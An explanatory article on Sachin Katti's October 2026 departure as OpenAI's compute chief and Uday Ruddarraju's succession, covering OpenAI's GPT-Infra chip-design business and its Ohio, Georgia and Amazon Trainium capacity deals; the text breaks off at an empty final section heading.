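# Sachin Katti's departure as OpenAI's infrastructure chief and Uday Ruddarraju's succession, October 2026

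## What was announced, and what OpenAI's compute organization does

Sachin Katti, who led infrastructure at OpenAI, announced on October 14, 2026 that he was leaving after about a year at the company. He said his last day would be November 15 and that he planned to advise the company afterward. His successor is Uday Ruddarraju (some reports spell the name Ruddaraju), OpenAI's chief technology officer for compute and a former executive at Elon Musk's xAI. Ruddarraju now leads the whole compute organization, which plans, buys, builds and operates the computing capacity behind OpenAI's models.

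The position matters because it involves large sums and long commitments. *Sachin Katti leaving OpenAI “to build something new”* (Kumar, 2026), an article in the Indian American news site The American Bazaar, put OpenAI's target for total compute spending at roughly $600 billion by 2030. Some of the largest sites will not be complete until 2032, so whoever signs for them commits the company for much longer than the year Katti spent there.

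### Compute and how companies measure it

In the AI industry, "compute" means the chips, buildings and power supply that companies use to train and run models. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which can carry out many simple calculations at once. Some companies, including Google and Amazon, also design their own AI chips. A single chip is of little use for a large model, so data centers hold many thousands of them in racks, along with a fast network to connect them, data storage and cooling equipment.

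OpenAI needs this capacity for two kinds of work. The first is training, in which engineers repeatedly feed a model text and other data, measure the error in its predictions, and slightly adjust its parameters (the numbers that determine its output). In a large training run, thousands of chips work on the same job for weeks or months. They exchange results constantly, so they usually have to sit close together, and one faulty part can hold up the rest. Ruddarraju worked on such a run at xAI, which used 100,000 GPUs to train Grok 3, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI hands its data centre and compute operation*.

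Serving, which engineers also call inference, means running the finished model to answer users. Each request occupies a few chips for a short time, and the company can send it to any site with spare capacity. But requests arrive at all hours, and their number grows with the number of users and how much each one asks for. When capacity is short, serving and training compete for the same chips, and the company can delay a training run by a week but not its responses to customers. Axios' *OpenAI plans 3.2-gigawatt data center in Georgia* (2026) describes computing infrastructure as a major constraint on how quickly AI improves and how broadly companies can deploy it.

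Companies usually state the size of a data center by the electrical power it can draw, measured in gigawatts. One gigawatt is one billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. If an AI chip needs two kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, one gigawatt is enough for half a million chips. Companies use power rather than the number of chips because chips differ widely between manufacturers and generations, and a building outlasts several generations of them. Electricity is also often the hardest thing to obtain. For OpenAI's site in Ohio, the developer SB Energy, a unit of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, plans a $33 billion power plant and $4.2 billion of transmission lines, as SiliconANGLE reported in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (2026).

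Gigawatts don't measure how much computing a site will do, since newer chips do more work per watt. Gigawatt figures also don't all count the same thing. OpenAI (2026) gives the size of the Ohio site as about 8 "gigawatts-IT", meaning the power that goes to the computing equipment. SiliconANGLE called the same site a 10-gigawatt campus, apparently because OpenAI expects at least 10 gigawatts of new energy infrastructure to support it. A data center also needs electricity for cooling and loses some in conversion, which would explain at least part of the gap. Washington Examiner's *OpenAI and Nvidia join forces for new enormous Ohio data center* gives "at least 8 gigawatts" of electrical power and does not separate the two measures. Comparisons between sites or companies can therefore easily be off by a quarter.

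The distinction between secured and operating capacity is more important. Capacity is secured once a contract or plan provides for it, even if construction hasn't started. It is operating once the site is complete, powered and running. In August 2026 OpenAI announced an agreement to "secure" the Ohio capacity, and construction will take six years, through 2032. OpenAI can't use any part of the site to train models or serve users until that part is ready.

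### Renting, leasing and building

An AI company can get compute in three main ways, which differ in who owns the site and who loses money if something goes wrong.

The quickest way to get computing capacity is to rent servers from a cloud company such as Microsoft, Google or Amazon Web Services (AWS), which buys the chips and finds the electricity. Renting requires little upfront capital, but the customer pays the provider's profit margin and has to accept the provider's schedule. OpenAI decided to rent more servers rather than build its own data centers, according to two unnamed people whom Gardizy cites in *OpenAI Names New Infrastructure Leaders Following Stargate Strategy Shift*, an article for the technology news site The Information.

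Alternatively, a developer can build a data center for a single tenant and lease it the whole site, as in OpenAI's Ohio deal. SB Energy will build, own and operate the site under a 20-year lease, and OpenAI will pay only as finished capacity becomes available, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI, Nvidia, SB Energy finalize Ohio AI infrastructure deal*. Construction delays therefore hurt the developer first. The developer and its lenders, in turn, depend on the tenant being able to pay rent for two decades. In Ohio, the chipmaker Nvidia reduces that risk by providing credit support for the first 4.25 gigawatts, and OpenAI will run only Nvidia equipment there. Such support can be a payment guarantee, in which one company promises to cover another's lease or power payments if the other company defaults.

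Finally, a company can build for itself, which gives it the most control over the design but also makes it responsible for any delays and cost overruns. The clearest example at OpenAI is a site near Savannah, Georgia, which Constantin describes as the first that the company designed and led itself. Its 3.2 gigawatts of power will arrive in phases from 2028 to 2032. OpenAI announced the plan in July 2026, so the preference for renting that Gardizy's sources described evidently had exceptions.

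OpenAI also has to deal with local politics, whether it builds a site or leases one. In Georgia, Axios reported, OpenAI said that guarantees were in place against higher electricity prices for households, and that it would cut its own consumption at times of high demand before others had to. In Ohio, where it is only the tenant, it has promised to pay the project's energy and infrastructure costs and to use water responsibly.

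### What the head of compute decides

According to CNBC, as relayed by Kumar, the compute organization is responsible for developing OpenAI's infrastructure roadmap and ensuring that the company can train and serve its models.

The roadmap is largely a forecast. Because the first power in Georgia arrives in 2028, someone at OpenAI had to judge in 2026 how much computing the models and users of the following years would need. If the estimate is too low, the company has to ration capacity between researchers and customers, and if it is too high, the company pays for idle buildings and chips. The head of compute also has to decide how much to rent, lease or build, which suppliers' chips to use, where to put the sites and how fast to proceed. These choices depend on one another. A commitment to one chipmaker can bring financial support, as in Ohio, but makes it harder to switch to a cheaper chip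 later.

By most accounts, Katti spent much of his time on this side of the work. 东方财富网's *OpenAI算力业务负责人据悉将离职* (2026), a Chinese report from Jiemian News, credits him with controlling the pace of Stargate and with further supply agreements with vendors such as AWS. Stargate is the program, announced in January 2025, to invest $500 billion in 10 gigawatts of US AI infrastructure with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX.

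As chief technology officer for compute, Ruddarraju was responsible for data centers, GPU clusters, networking, storage and the software that makes many machines work as one, according to Entrepreneur India's *5 Things to Know About Uday Ruddarraju*. In a recruiting message that the Indian news site The South First quoted, he also listed manufacturing and civil, mechanical and electrical engineering. He described the aim as "the world's largest compute footprint". Constantin writes that the October change put OpenAI's compute and infrastructure under one executive.

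Even so, no head of compute makes these decisions alone. By March 2026, the chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked for months of spending trillions of dollars on data centers. Bloomberg's *The Former Academic Guiding OpenAI's Trillion-Dollar AI Buildout* (2026), published that month, describes Katti as only "in part" responsible for making that happen. Contracts of this size presumably need the approval of the chief executive and the board, so it is difficult to tell from the outside which of the year's agreements reflect Katti's own judgment and which he carried out for others.

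### What Katti, OpenAI and Ruddarraju said

Katti made his announcement in a LinkedIn post, an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed who would succeed him, and Ruddarraju spoke to Bloomberg. Their accounts agree on the basic facts, but the coverage differs slightly on where Katti posted and who disclosed his advisory role. 财经网's *OpenAI基础设施与算力负责人辞职* (2026), a notice on the Chinese business site Caijing, attributes both his last day and the advisory role to his LinkedIn post. IT之家's *入职约1年：OpenAI基础设施与AI算力负责人卡蒂离职* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT Home, says he announced his resignation on X and attributes the advisory role to people familiar with the matter. He may have posted in both places, but the LinkedIn version is better supported because Kumar quotes from that post at length.

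Katti presented his departure as his own choice but said little about his reasons. He wrote that "after an incredible year at OpenAI" he had "decided to move on to build something new". He added that AI "is reshaping the entire computing stack", meaning all the layers of hardware and software from the chip upwards, and that this was still in its "early innings". He did not explain why he was leaving eleven months after he joined, with the largest sites still years from completion. Departing executives seldom air disagreements in such posts, which colleagues, business partners and possible investors all read. The lack of any mention of conflict is therefore weak evidence that there was none, and it is not evidence that there was one.

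Most of the post, as Kumar quotes it, is about what OpenAI achieved during the year. Katti wrote that the company had "secured double-digit gigawatts of new compute capacity", which means at least ten, but he gave no total or breakdown by site. That figure is for secured capacity, and the passages Kumar quotes include no figure for capacity already operating. Katti listed Ohio, Portsmouth, Georgia and Trainium (a line of Amazon chips) as locations and projects, and he thanked nine partner companies, including Nvidia and the cloud provider CoreWeave.

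The other achievement was GPT-Infra, an OpenAI business that applies the company's models to work such as designing semiconductors. Katti, who had run it since July, said it had gone from an idea to "a real business with customers and partners in just three months". He did not name the customers or mention any revenue, so the claim is hard to check. Ruddarraju takes over Katti's other responsibilities, but Constantin reports that GPT-Infra moves to Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's chip work.

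In a brief statement, OpenAI's spokesperson confirmed that Ruddarraju would replace Katti and lead the overall compute organization. The word "overall" indicates that Ruddarraju's remit is wider than before. As reported, the spokesperson did not explain why Katti was leaving or say whether someone else would become chief technology officer for compute. Katti expressed "total confidence in Uday and the team to carry it forward", as an outgoing manager would be expected to do when the company names his successor the same day.

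Ruddarraju's remarks are more informative because they touch on how the two men had divided the work. "Sachin has done an incredible job maintaining the commercial partnerships," he told Bloomberg, as quoted by Constantin. He expected a smooth handover, though no one could know that on the day of the announcement, and said he would now have to spend more time on the commercial side. This implies that Katti had handled much of the relationship with cloud companies, chipmakers and developers, and that Ruddarraju had been less involved in it. Because the organization depends on so many outside partners, a change of leader is most likely to cause difficulties in this part of the job. However, the business leaders who worked under Katti are keeping their positions, which should preserve some of the contacts.

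None of the accounts specifies the length, pay or subject of Katti's advisory role, or whom he will report to. At some companies such an adviser takes part in negotiations for months, while at others the title is mostly a courtesy. An advisory agreement can also affect whether a former executive continues to earn shares and whom he may work for, but it is unknown whether Katti's does either. The arrangement suggests that he and OpenAI parted on workable terms, at least in October.

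The only clue to the new venture is Katti's statement that the job had given him a view of chips and systems, data centers, energy, supply chains, financing and the economics of AI, and that he wanted to bring what he had learned together. He has founded companies before, so a start-up in AI infrastructure is a reasonable guess, but those fields cover nearly the entire industry. The venture could design chips, develop power projects or arrange loans for data centers. Katti did not say whether it would sell to OpenAI, compete with it or have nothing to do with it. A continuing advisory role would fit a supplier better than a competitor, though this is an inference from how such roles usually work.

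News coverage of Katti appears to have stopped within a few days of the announcement. As of early December 2026, no news outlet seems to have reported the venture's name, field or backers, or the terms on which he advises OpenAI. No published source seems to confirm that he left on November 15 as planned.

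## Katti's career and his changing job at OpenAI

Katti spent most of his career on wireless networks before moving to data centers. He had been head of AI at the chipmaker Intel for only seven months when OpenAI hired him in November 2025. His job at OpenAI then changed at least twice in eight months, and the sources give him several different titles.

### Stanford, Kumu Networks and Uhana

Katti studied at the Indian Institute of Technology in Bombay and received his doctorate in electrical engineering and computer science from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2009, according to Kumar. RAISE Summit's conference biography, *Sachin Katti*, dates his Stanford professorship to 2010 and lists his field as next-generation networks and systems. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Taps Intel’s Sachin Katti to Build Compute Backbone for AGI* credits him with nearly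 15 years at Stanford before he moved to industry. That figure is too high unless it includes the years when he worked at Intel while holding a Stanford post.

His lab's research included full-duplex radio. Most radios can't send and receive on the same frequency at the same time because their own transmission drowns out the incoming signal, so they either take turns or use two frequencies. A full-duplex radio sends and receives at once on one frequency, which could in principle double the data a band carries.

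To do this, the radio has to remove its own signal from what it receives. If it transmits at a tenth of a watt and the background noise at its receiver is a trillionth of a watt, it has to weaken its own signal by a factor of 100 billion, or 110 decibels, to bring it down to the level of the noise. Subtracting a copy of the signal it is sending isn't enough, because its amplifier distorts the signal slightly on the way out, and walls and furniture send back echoes, each with its own delay and strength.

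Full-duplex designs therefore usually cancel the signal in stages. First, the radio passes a copy of its outgoing signal through circuits that delay and weaken it to match the leak into the receiver, then subtracts the result. This has to happen before the receiver converts the incoming signal into numbers, because the converter has a limited range. If the radio's own signal fills that range, the faint signal from the other side is lost to rounding. Software then compares what the radio sent with what came back, estimates the remaining echoes and distortion, and subtracts those too. It has to keep revising this estimate, which soon goes out of date when people or objects move.

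Katti co-founded Kumu Networks, in Sunnyvale, California, to turn this research into products. He also co-founded Uhana, which built an AI platform to monitor and optimize mobile networks and is now part of the software company VMware. Kumar calls him chief executive only of Uhana, while CRN's *Intel AI Leader Sachin Katti Decamps To OpenAI* (2025), which relies on his LinkedIn profile, calls him chief executive of Kumu. He may have held both posts at different times.

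### Four years at Intel

Katti joined Intel in late 2021 or early 2022. Bloomberg reported that he likes to say he never had a real job before that, which is presumably a joke, given the two companies. From early 2023 he led Intel's Network and Edge Group, whose business was close to his research. (Edge computing means processing data near where it arises, for example in a factory or a cell tower, instead of in a distant data center.)

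In April 2025 Lip-Bu Tan, who had become Intel's chief executive the month before, made Katti chief technology and AI officer. In a memo that CRN quoted, Tan put him in charge of Intel's overall AI strategy, its AI product plans, its research division, Intel Labs, and its relations with start-ups and software developers.

Intel was far behind in this market. It had missed even its modest 2024 sales target of $500 million for its Gaudi AI chips, and it changed its data center strategy under Tan. In October 2025 it presented an energy-efficient GPU with 160 gigabytes of memory and promised a new one every year. Katti left the following month, too early to judge the plan by its results.

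At Intel, Katti learned how a chip supplier plans its products and deals with customers, which was useful because he was about to negotiate with several suppliers. No published account of his career mentions him building or operating large data centers. Ruddarraju, by contrast, ran infrastructure at xAI before joining OpenAI.

### The hire of November 2025

Katti's move from Intel to OpenAI became public on November 10, 2025, in posts on X and a statement from Intel. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, wrote that he was "incredibly excited to work with him on designing and building our compute infrastructure". He added that it would power OpenAI's research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with abilities like a human's, and bring its applications to more people. Katti described the job in similar terms and thanked Intel for four years of "leading networking,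 edge computing and AI".

In a brief statement, Intel thanked Katti for his contributions and announced that Tan would run the AI and Advanced Technologies groups himself. "AI remains one of Intel’s highest strategic priorities," it said, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Intel AI Chief Leaves for OpenAI After Less Than a Year* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Intel's CTO and AI chief leaves for OpenAI* (2025) called the loss "a poor look for Intel" and noted that one of Katti's direct reports had left the week before. It also warned that Katti was "biting off a lot", since OpenAI had already promised hundreds of billions of dollars of infrastructure and still needed the money, chips, power and water for it.

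### From industrial compute to Stargate

OpenAI does not seem to have published a formal notice of the appointment, which may be why the sources disagree about his first title. Tom's Hardware later wrote that OpenAI had hired him to lead its infrastructure organization. On the investors' site iTiger, *OpenAI Appoints New Infrastructure Head Following Strategic Shift in Stargate Initiative* says he became infrastructure head in late November, a couple of weeks after the announcement. From the following spring, sources most often call him head of industrial compute. His conference biography uses that title and describes the job as the "strategy and execution" of the infrastructure for training and serving models.

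Katti did not control all of Stargate at first. Several Stargate leaders reported directly to Brockman, according to iTiger. In March 2026, OpenAI divided its compute and infrastructure staff into three groups. *OpenAI Reshuffles Leadership Amid Data Center Strategy Reset* (Oladimeji, 2026) lists them as data center design, partnerships with cloud and chip companies, and operating the facilities OpenAI uses. After this change, Katti oversaw the Stargate groups.

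The March date is less well supported than the number of articles suggests. In a March 18 article, Oladimeji took the new structure from Gardizy, who relied on unnamed sources. iTiger's account is so similar that it probably has the same origin. Later events fit the date, however. In March Katti was already publicly explaining Stargate decisions. OpenAI had just dropped a planned expansion of its campus in Abilene, Texas, and he told the trade publication Data Center Dynamics that the company "chose to put that additional capacity in other locations". The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Abandons Own Data Center Plans, Reshuffles Stargate Leadership as Financing Falters*, which quoted the remark, called him head of industrial compute, so he seems to have taken on Stargate without a change of title.

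Analytics Insight's *OpenAI Reshapes Compute Team as Three Executives Exit and Stargate UK Pauses* reported that when three Stargate executives left, OpenAI pointed to Katti's "recent appointment" to lead the industrial compute organization. "Recent" would be an odd description if he had held that job since November. OpenAI may have meant the larger job he received in March, or he may have joined in November under the looser title of infrastructure head and become head of industrial compute only later. The published evidence doesn't show which explanation is correct.

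### July 2026: compute strategy and GPT-Infra

Katti's job changed again in July. On July 23 he appeared in San Francisco with Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, to discuss the chipmaker's new Helios systems and OpenAI's growing need for computing power. AMD (2026) gave his title as vice president of compute strategy. Katti also began to run GPT-Infra that month, according to Constantin, and Ruddarraju became chief technology officer for compute. The strategy title and the GPT-Infra role come from separate sources, so they may not have been a single job.

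"Strategy" sounds narrower than "infrastructure", and a new technology chief for the same field would normally take over some of the technical decisions. Even so, Katti kept considerable authority. In August, Baxtel's *OpenAI’s Head Of Data Centers Chris Malone Departs Amid Leadership Changes* reported that he was still overseeing Stargate. TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues* reported that Malone had been moved to report to Katti before leaving. Katti most likely kept the plans and partnerships while Ruddarraju took charge of the engineering. That fits Ruddarraju's remarks in October, but OpenAI hasn't published a description of either job.

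### How a language model helps design a chip

The language models behind GPT-Infra can help design chips because much of the work is writing code. Engineers use a special programming language to describe what each circuit should do at every tick of the chip's clock. Software then translates this description into logic gates and arranges the gates and wires on the silicon. At each step, the engineers check that the circuit still does what they intended. When they are satisfied, they send the design to the factory, a step called tape-out.

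A model can write and revise this code much as it does other code, and other programs can grade the result. For example, an AI chip contains many thousands of circuits that multiply two numbers. The model generates a new design for this circuit, one program tests whether it gives the same answers as the old one, and another estimates its size, speed and power consumption. If the new circuit is correct and smaller, the model can start from it in the next round. Otherwise, the engineers discard it. This loop can run thousands of times with little human work, and a small saving in one multiplier adds up over the whole chip.

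OpenAI had done similar work before Katti arrived. In October 2025 Brockman said on a podcast that the company had used its own models in developing a chip with Broadcom and had achieved "massive area reductions". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI partners with Broadcom to deploy 10 gigawatts of AI hardware* (2025) quotes him describing how OpenAI took components that people had already optimized and applied large amounts of computing power to them.

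That chip is Jalapeño, which OpenAI designed for running finished models. OpenAI (2026) presented it in June and said it had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which the company believes is the fastest development ever for an advanced, high-performance chip of this kind. Roach (2026), in *‘This is how AI should be used’*, wrote that this saved half the usual time.

It is hard to tell how much of this is due to AI. OpenAI also credited Broadcom's experience and the close cooperation between its own software and hardware engineers, and said only that the models had sped up "parts of" the work. Nobody designed the same chip without the models for comparison. The length of the project is also uncertain. Ben Lorica, who interviewed the chip's lead designer for a podcast, mentions in *Inside OpenAI’s First Chip* (2026) that he had heard 16 and 19 months as well as nine. The longer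 figures may include the early planning.

The evidence for individual circuits is more direct, because engineers can measure a circuit before and after a change. In November 2026 OpenAI described how its models had improved Jalapeño's compute blocks, the parts that do the arithmetic. The models also improved processor cores based on RISC-V, an open standard. OpenAI also had them design a RISC-V core from a written specification, which is harder than improving a working one.

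### What GPT-Infra sells

GPT-Infra seems to have no public price list or product description. The closest thing is an account of OpenAI's plans that its finance chief, Sarah Friar, gave in September 2026. According to The News International's *OpenAI pushes specialized AI into chip design* (2026), OpenAI offers companies AI tailored to particular industries, including chip design, life sciences and financial services. For chip design, it uses the models that helped with Jalapeño and aims to improve customers' engineering and shorten their development times.

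Friar also said OpenAI was experimenting with pricing based on business results instead of model usage. In chip design, that could mean charging for each month saved or for a smaller circuit. The article doesn't mention GPT-Infra, but the description matches closely enough that it is probably the same business, or at least part of it.

The likely customers are companies that design chips. AMD is the only one that OpenAI has linked to this kind of work in its published material. OpenAI wrote in November that it was using its approach to Jalapeño to improve hardware with AMD. AMD had described a related project in July, in which the two companies are studying how models could write more of the software that makes AMD's chips run efficiently. Neither company disclosed whether AMD pays for any of this. AMD also sells chips to OpenAI, so the work could be part of that supplier relationship.

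Katti's claim that GPT-Infra became a real business within three months is plausible but unproven. The timing fits, since Friar was already talking about such sales in September. Roach also wrote that the industry had "come knocking" to learn how OpenAI had worked so fast, which shows interest, though not sales. But few customers could have taken a chip from first design to tape-out in three months, so the first contracts were probably trials or work on parts of existing designs. Some customers may also hesitate to show their designs to a company that now makes chips itself.

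### The transfer to Richard Ho

OpenAI does not appear to have explained why it gave GPT-Infra to Richard Ho, its vice president of hardware, but the choice is easy to understand. Ho led the work on Jalapeño, the business's best advertisement. Before OpenAI, he helped build several generations of Google's AI chips and worked on Anton, a line of supercomputers for simulating molecules. He also co-founded 0-In Design Automation, which made tools for checking chip designs and was later bought by Mentor Graphics, according to Optica's *Richard Ho*. So he has already sold software to the kind of engineers GPT-Infra wants as customers. The transfer also moves the business from the compute organization to the people who developed the method.

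Ho seems more cautious than Katti was in his post. Constantin reported that in October Ho expressed less than full trust, apparently in the models' work on chips. Chip designers have good reason for caution because many errors in a finished chip are permanent, unlike software errors, which programmers can correct after release. Fixing the design can mean a new production run and months of delay. Automatic checks catch only the kinds of errors engineers thought to test for, so a model searching for the smallest circuit may find one that passes every test but fails in a case nobody considered.

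## The computing capacity secured in Katti's year

Katti's claim that OpenAI "secured double-digit gigawatts of new compute capacity" is correct if it refers to capacity promised in contracts or published plans. The three largest projects on his list total about 13 gigawatts: 8 in Ohio, 3.2 in Georgia and 2 from Amazon's Trainium chips. OpenAI announced all three between February and August 2026, while Katti was at the company. But neither the Ohio site nor the Georgia site will open before 2028, and both still needed financing when OpenAI announced them.

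OpenAI and its partners have published these terms:

| | Georgia | Ohio | Trainium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 3.2 GW of power from the utility | About 8 GW for computing equipment | About 2 GW |
| Partners | Georgia Power | SB Energy, Nvidia, US Department of Energy | Amazon Web Services (AWS) |
| Owner | Not announced; OpenAI leads the development | SB Energy | AWS |
| Who pays | OpenAI; financing still open | OpenAI, under a 20-year lease that Nvidia partly guarantees | OpenAI, $100 billion over eight years |
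| Announced | July 22, 2026 | August 17, 2026 | February 27, 2026 |
| Expected opening | In phases, 2028 to 2032 | In phases, 2028 to 2032 | No date for the full amount; newest chips from 2027 |

### Adding up the gigawatts

The total is approximate because the Ohio figure counts only the power for computing equipment, while the Georgia figure counts all the power the utility will deliver. In the joint announcement of the Ohio deal, Nvidia (2026) gave a ratio of 10 gigawatts of generation to 8 of computing. At that ratio, Georgia would have about 2.6 gigawatts for computing, and the three projects would total 12.6 gigawatts. OpenAI and Amazon did not specify which measure they used for Trainium, but the total is above 10 gigawatts either way.

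The total would fall below ten gigawatts without the second half of the Ohio campus. Nvidia has promised financial support for only the first 4.25 gigawatts there, which would bring the three projects to slightly less than nine. OpenAI's agreement covers all 8 gigawatts at the campus, so Katti had grounds to include them. The second half is less certain, though, because SB Energy may find it harder to borrow for buildings that Nvidia doesn't back.

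The "Ohio" and "Portsmouth" projects that Katti listed separately are most likely the same one. The campus is called PORTS-Pike because it stands partly on the grounds of the former Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant, a federal uranium enrichment site in Pike County. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* places it "in Portsmouth, Ohio", a city in the next county. Katti may have named the campus twice by accident or thought of its private and federal land as separate projects. He could also have meant Lordstown, a smaller Stargate site in Ohio, but OpenAI announced that one in September 2025, before he joined. OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced another Ohio site of this size during his year, so the 8 gigawatts should count only once.

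### Georgia

The Georgia site, which OpenAI calls Project Camellia, will have four buildings on 1,400 acres in Effingham County, according to w.media's *OpenAI plans to build its own 3.2 GW data center campus* (2026).

The commonly cited price of $30 billion is Katti's estimate, which he gave to Bloomberg. County leaders put the project at $20 billion. eWeek's *OpenAI Plans 3.2GW Georgia Data Center* (2026) explains that OpenAI plans to invest $20 billion to qualify for an incentive package, while the complete project could cost more than $30 billion.

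In July the project was at an early stage. OpenAI wrote in *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026) that significant work remained on infrastructure, phasing, design, financing and the operating model, so it had not yet settled who would fund or run the site. It had mainly secured electricity, though its phrase "we are contracting with Georgia Power" leaves open whether the two had already signed. Still, this is more than an intention, because power is so hard to obtain.

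The project also faces political opposition. Raphael Warnock, a US senator for Georgia, called for a statewide moratorium and criticized a lack of transparency in Effingham County and elsewhere, according to his office's *Warnock Visits Future OpenAI Data Center Site, Calls for Statewide Moratorium*. He can't impose a moratorium himself, and the county supports the project. It expects the tax revenue to cut the average homeowner's property tax by 40%, Axios reported. After the Democrats won the midterm elections in November, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company would go ahead with its data centers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion Despite Midterm Sweep* (2026).

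### Ohio

Work on the Ohio campus began before OpenAI publicly committed to it. In March 2026, SoftBank was backing the investment plan, the Department of Energy was offering the land, and the utility AEP Ohio was working on transmission. An initial phase of 800 megawatts was moving toward construction, but the campus as a whole had no announced tenant, according to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model*. OpenAI became the tenant in August. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) says the lease runs ten years, but OpenAI and Nvidia both say 20.

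OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts, a tenth of the campus's planned capacity, in 2028, largely over AEP's existing lines. The rest needs new power plants and transmission lines, and OpenAI says the whole development depends on infrastructure, permits, environmental reviews and financing. Plans for the site include 9.2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation, which US officials said Japan would fund under a 2025 trade deal, Axios reported. A delay in the gas plants would therefore hold up most of OpenAI's capacity at the site even if the buildings were ready.

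OpenAI also owns a stake in SB Energy, its landlord. Nvidia is becoming a part-owner too, by investing $1.5 billion.

### How Nvidia's guarantee works

Nvidia's guarantee protects SB Energy and, indirectly, the banks and investors that lend to it. They depend on two decades of rent from OpenAI, which is unprofitable and lacks an investment-grade credit rating, the kind given to borrowers with a low risk of default. The guarantee lets lenders rely on Nvidia's finances instead, so they will usually lend more at a lower interest rate. According to Fortune (2026), the purpose of Nvidia's support is to help SB Energy obtain financing.

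Nvidia (2026) said in its quarterly report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that its total obligations are capped at $105 billion. The guarantees cover defined portions of the lease and power payments for about 4.25 gigawatts. They take effect building by building, as each of nine phases is completed and its lease begins, so Nvidia owes nothing for a building that SB Energy never finishes. The first phase should be ready in Nvidia's fiscal year 2029, which starts in early 2028. Nvidia's exposure shrinks over each 20-year lease as OpenAI pays rent.

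State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026) describes the payment rules from a separate SEC filing. Nvidia has to pay if OpenAI misses its lease payments, or if OpenAI becomes insolvent and defaults on a lease. It then pays the difference between the lease's guaranteed minimum value and whatever a new lease or a sale brings in, rather than taking over the rent.

If OpenAI stopped paying for a building whose guaranteed value was $10 billion at the time, and a new tenant signed a lease worth $7 billion, Nvidia would owe $3 billion. It would owe nothing if the new lease were worth $10 billion. Nvidia can also take over the lease itself, or postpone the decision for up to a year while it covers certain costs. The filing did not include the schedule of minimum values, so outsiders know the most Nvidia could lose in a default but can't calculate the probable loss.

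Nvidia argues that the capacity would be easy to rent out again, because cloud companies, AI labs and start-ups all use its chips. That is plausible in normal times, but if OpenAI, one of the largest buyers of compute, had just defaulted, demand across the industry might well be weak when Nvidia needed a tenant for a huge campus in rural Ohio. State of AI makes this point and adds that nobody has ever had to re-let an AI site of several gigawatts, so there is no precedent for the price.

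OpenAI has agreed to repay whatever Nvidia pays under the guarantees. This promise does little to reduce the risk in the worst case, because OpenAI would owe the money only after failing to pay its rent. State of AI considers the promise nearly worthless for that reason, which goes slightly too far. A company can miss payments during a temporary cash shortage and recover later, and creditors often get something back even in a bankruptcy.

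The guarantees end early if OpenAI gets a satisfactory credit rating, since SB Energy's lenders would then have less need for Nvidia's backing. In return for the guarantees, Nvidia gets its exclusive position at the site, with limited exceptions. Nvidia estimates that each generation of its systems on the first 4.25 gigawatts could bring in $150 billion to $200 billion, and the buildings should outlast several generations.

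Critics call such deals circular because a supplier helps its own customer to buy from it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rejects the term because OpenAI will pay the lease. OpenAI will cover the rent if all goes well, but lenders will finance the buildings partly because of Nvidia's credit. Nvidia's shares fell about 4.5% during one trading day in July after reports that it might guarantee as much as $250 billion, according to Fortune. The final amount was less than half of that, but still 30 times the $3.5 billion maximum on Nvidia's similar guarantees for cloud companies.

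### What the guarantee comes to per gigawatt

Nvidia's $105 billion guarantee covers 4.25 of the campus's 8 gigawatts, or about $25 billion per gigawatt. Dividing it by all 8 gigawatts gives $13 billion, which understates the guarantee because Nvidia has an option but no obligation to support the rest of the campus.

The $25 billion is the most Nvidia might pay over 20 years, an average of about $1.2 billion per gigawatt per year. It isn't the cost of building a gigawatt, since part of it covers electricity, an operating cost. At an assumed 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, one gigawatt running continuously uses about $525 million of electricity a year, or more than $10 billion over the lease. Rent also has to cover SB Energy's interest and profit, and Nvidia guarantees only part of the payments.

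The guarantee doesn't cover the chips either, and they are the most expensive part of an AI data center. Nvidia's estimate of $150 billion to $200 billion per generation works out to $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that in August 2025 Huang put the full cost of a gigawatt of AI infrastructure at $50 billion to $60 billion. At that price, the whole Ohio campus would cost $400 billion to $480 billion with its first set of chips. State of AI cites reports that Nvidia was in separate talks about financing as much as $350 billion of chips for the site.

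The $30 billion for the Georgia site looks small by comparison, at a little over $9 billion per gigawatt. It most likely covers the buildings, cooling and electrical equipment but few or none of the chips. If so, OpenAI or a partner will also have to spend several times that amount to fill the site with chips.

### Trainium

The Amazon deal is the simplest of the three because OpenAI only rents capacity. In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to use about 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity in Amazon's data centers and to expand an existing $38 billion agreement with AWS by $100 billion over eight years (OpenAI, 2026). Amazon gave the same figures in its statement. The contract covers Trainium3 and Trainium4 chips, and Amazon expects to begin delivering Trainium4 in 2027.

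If the $100 billion paid only for those 2 gigawatts, OpenAI would pay about $6 billion per gigawatt per year, five times the average that Nvidia guarantees in Ohio. The difference is mostly because Amazon's price includes the chips and the staff to run them. The real rate may be lower, since the $100 billion may also cover other services.

Amazon also agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, $15 billion of it immediately and the rest once certain conditions are met. Some of the capacity will run OpenAI products that Amazon sells to its cloud customers, so not all of it is available for ChatGPT or training new models.

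Neither company named the data centers or published a schedule for the 2 gigawatts. Amazon can spread the work across its existing sites, so Trainium is the only one of the three projects that could have supplied OpenAI with capacity before Katti left.

### The other partners on Katti's list

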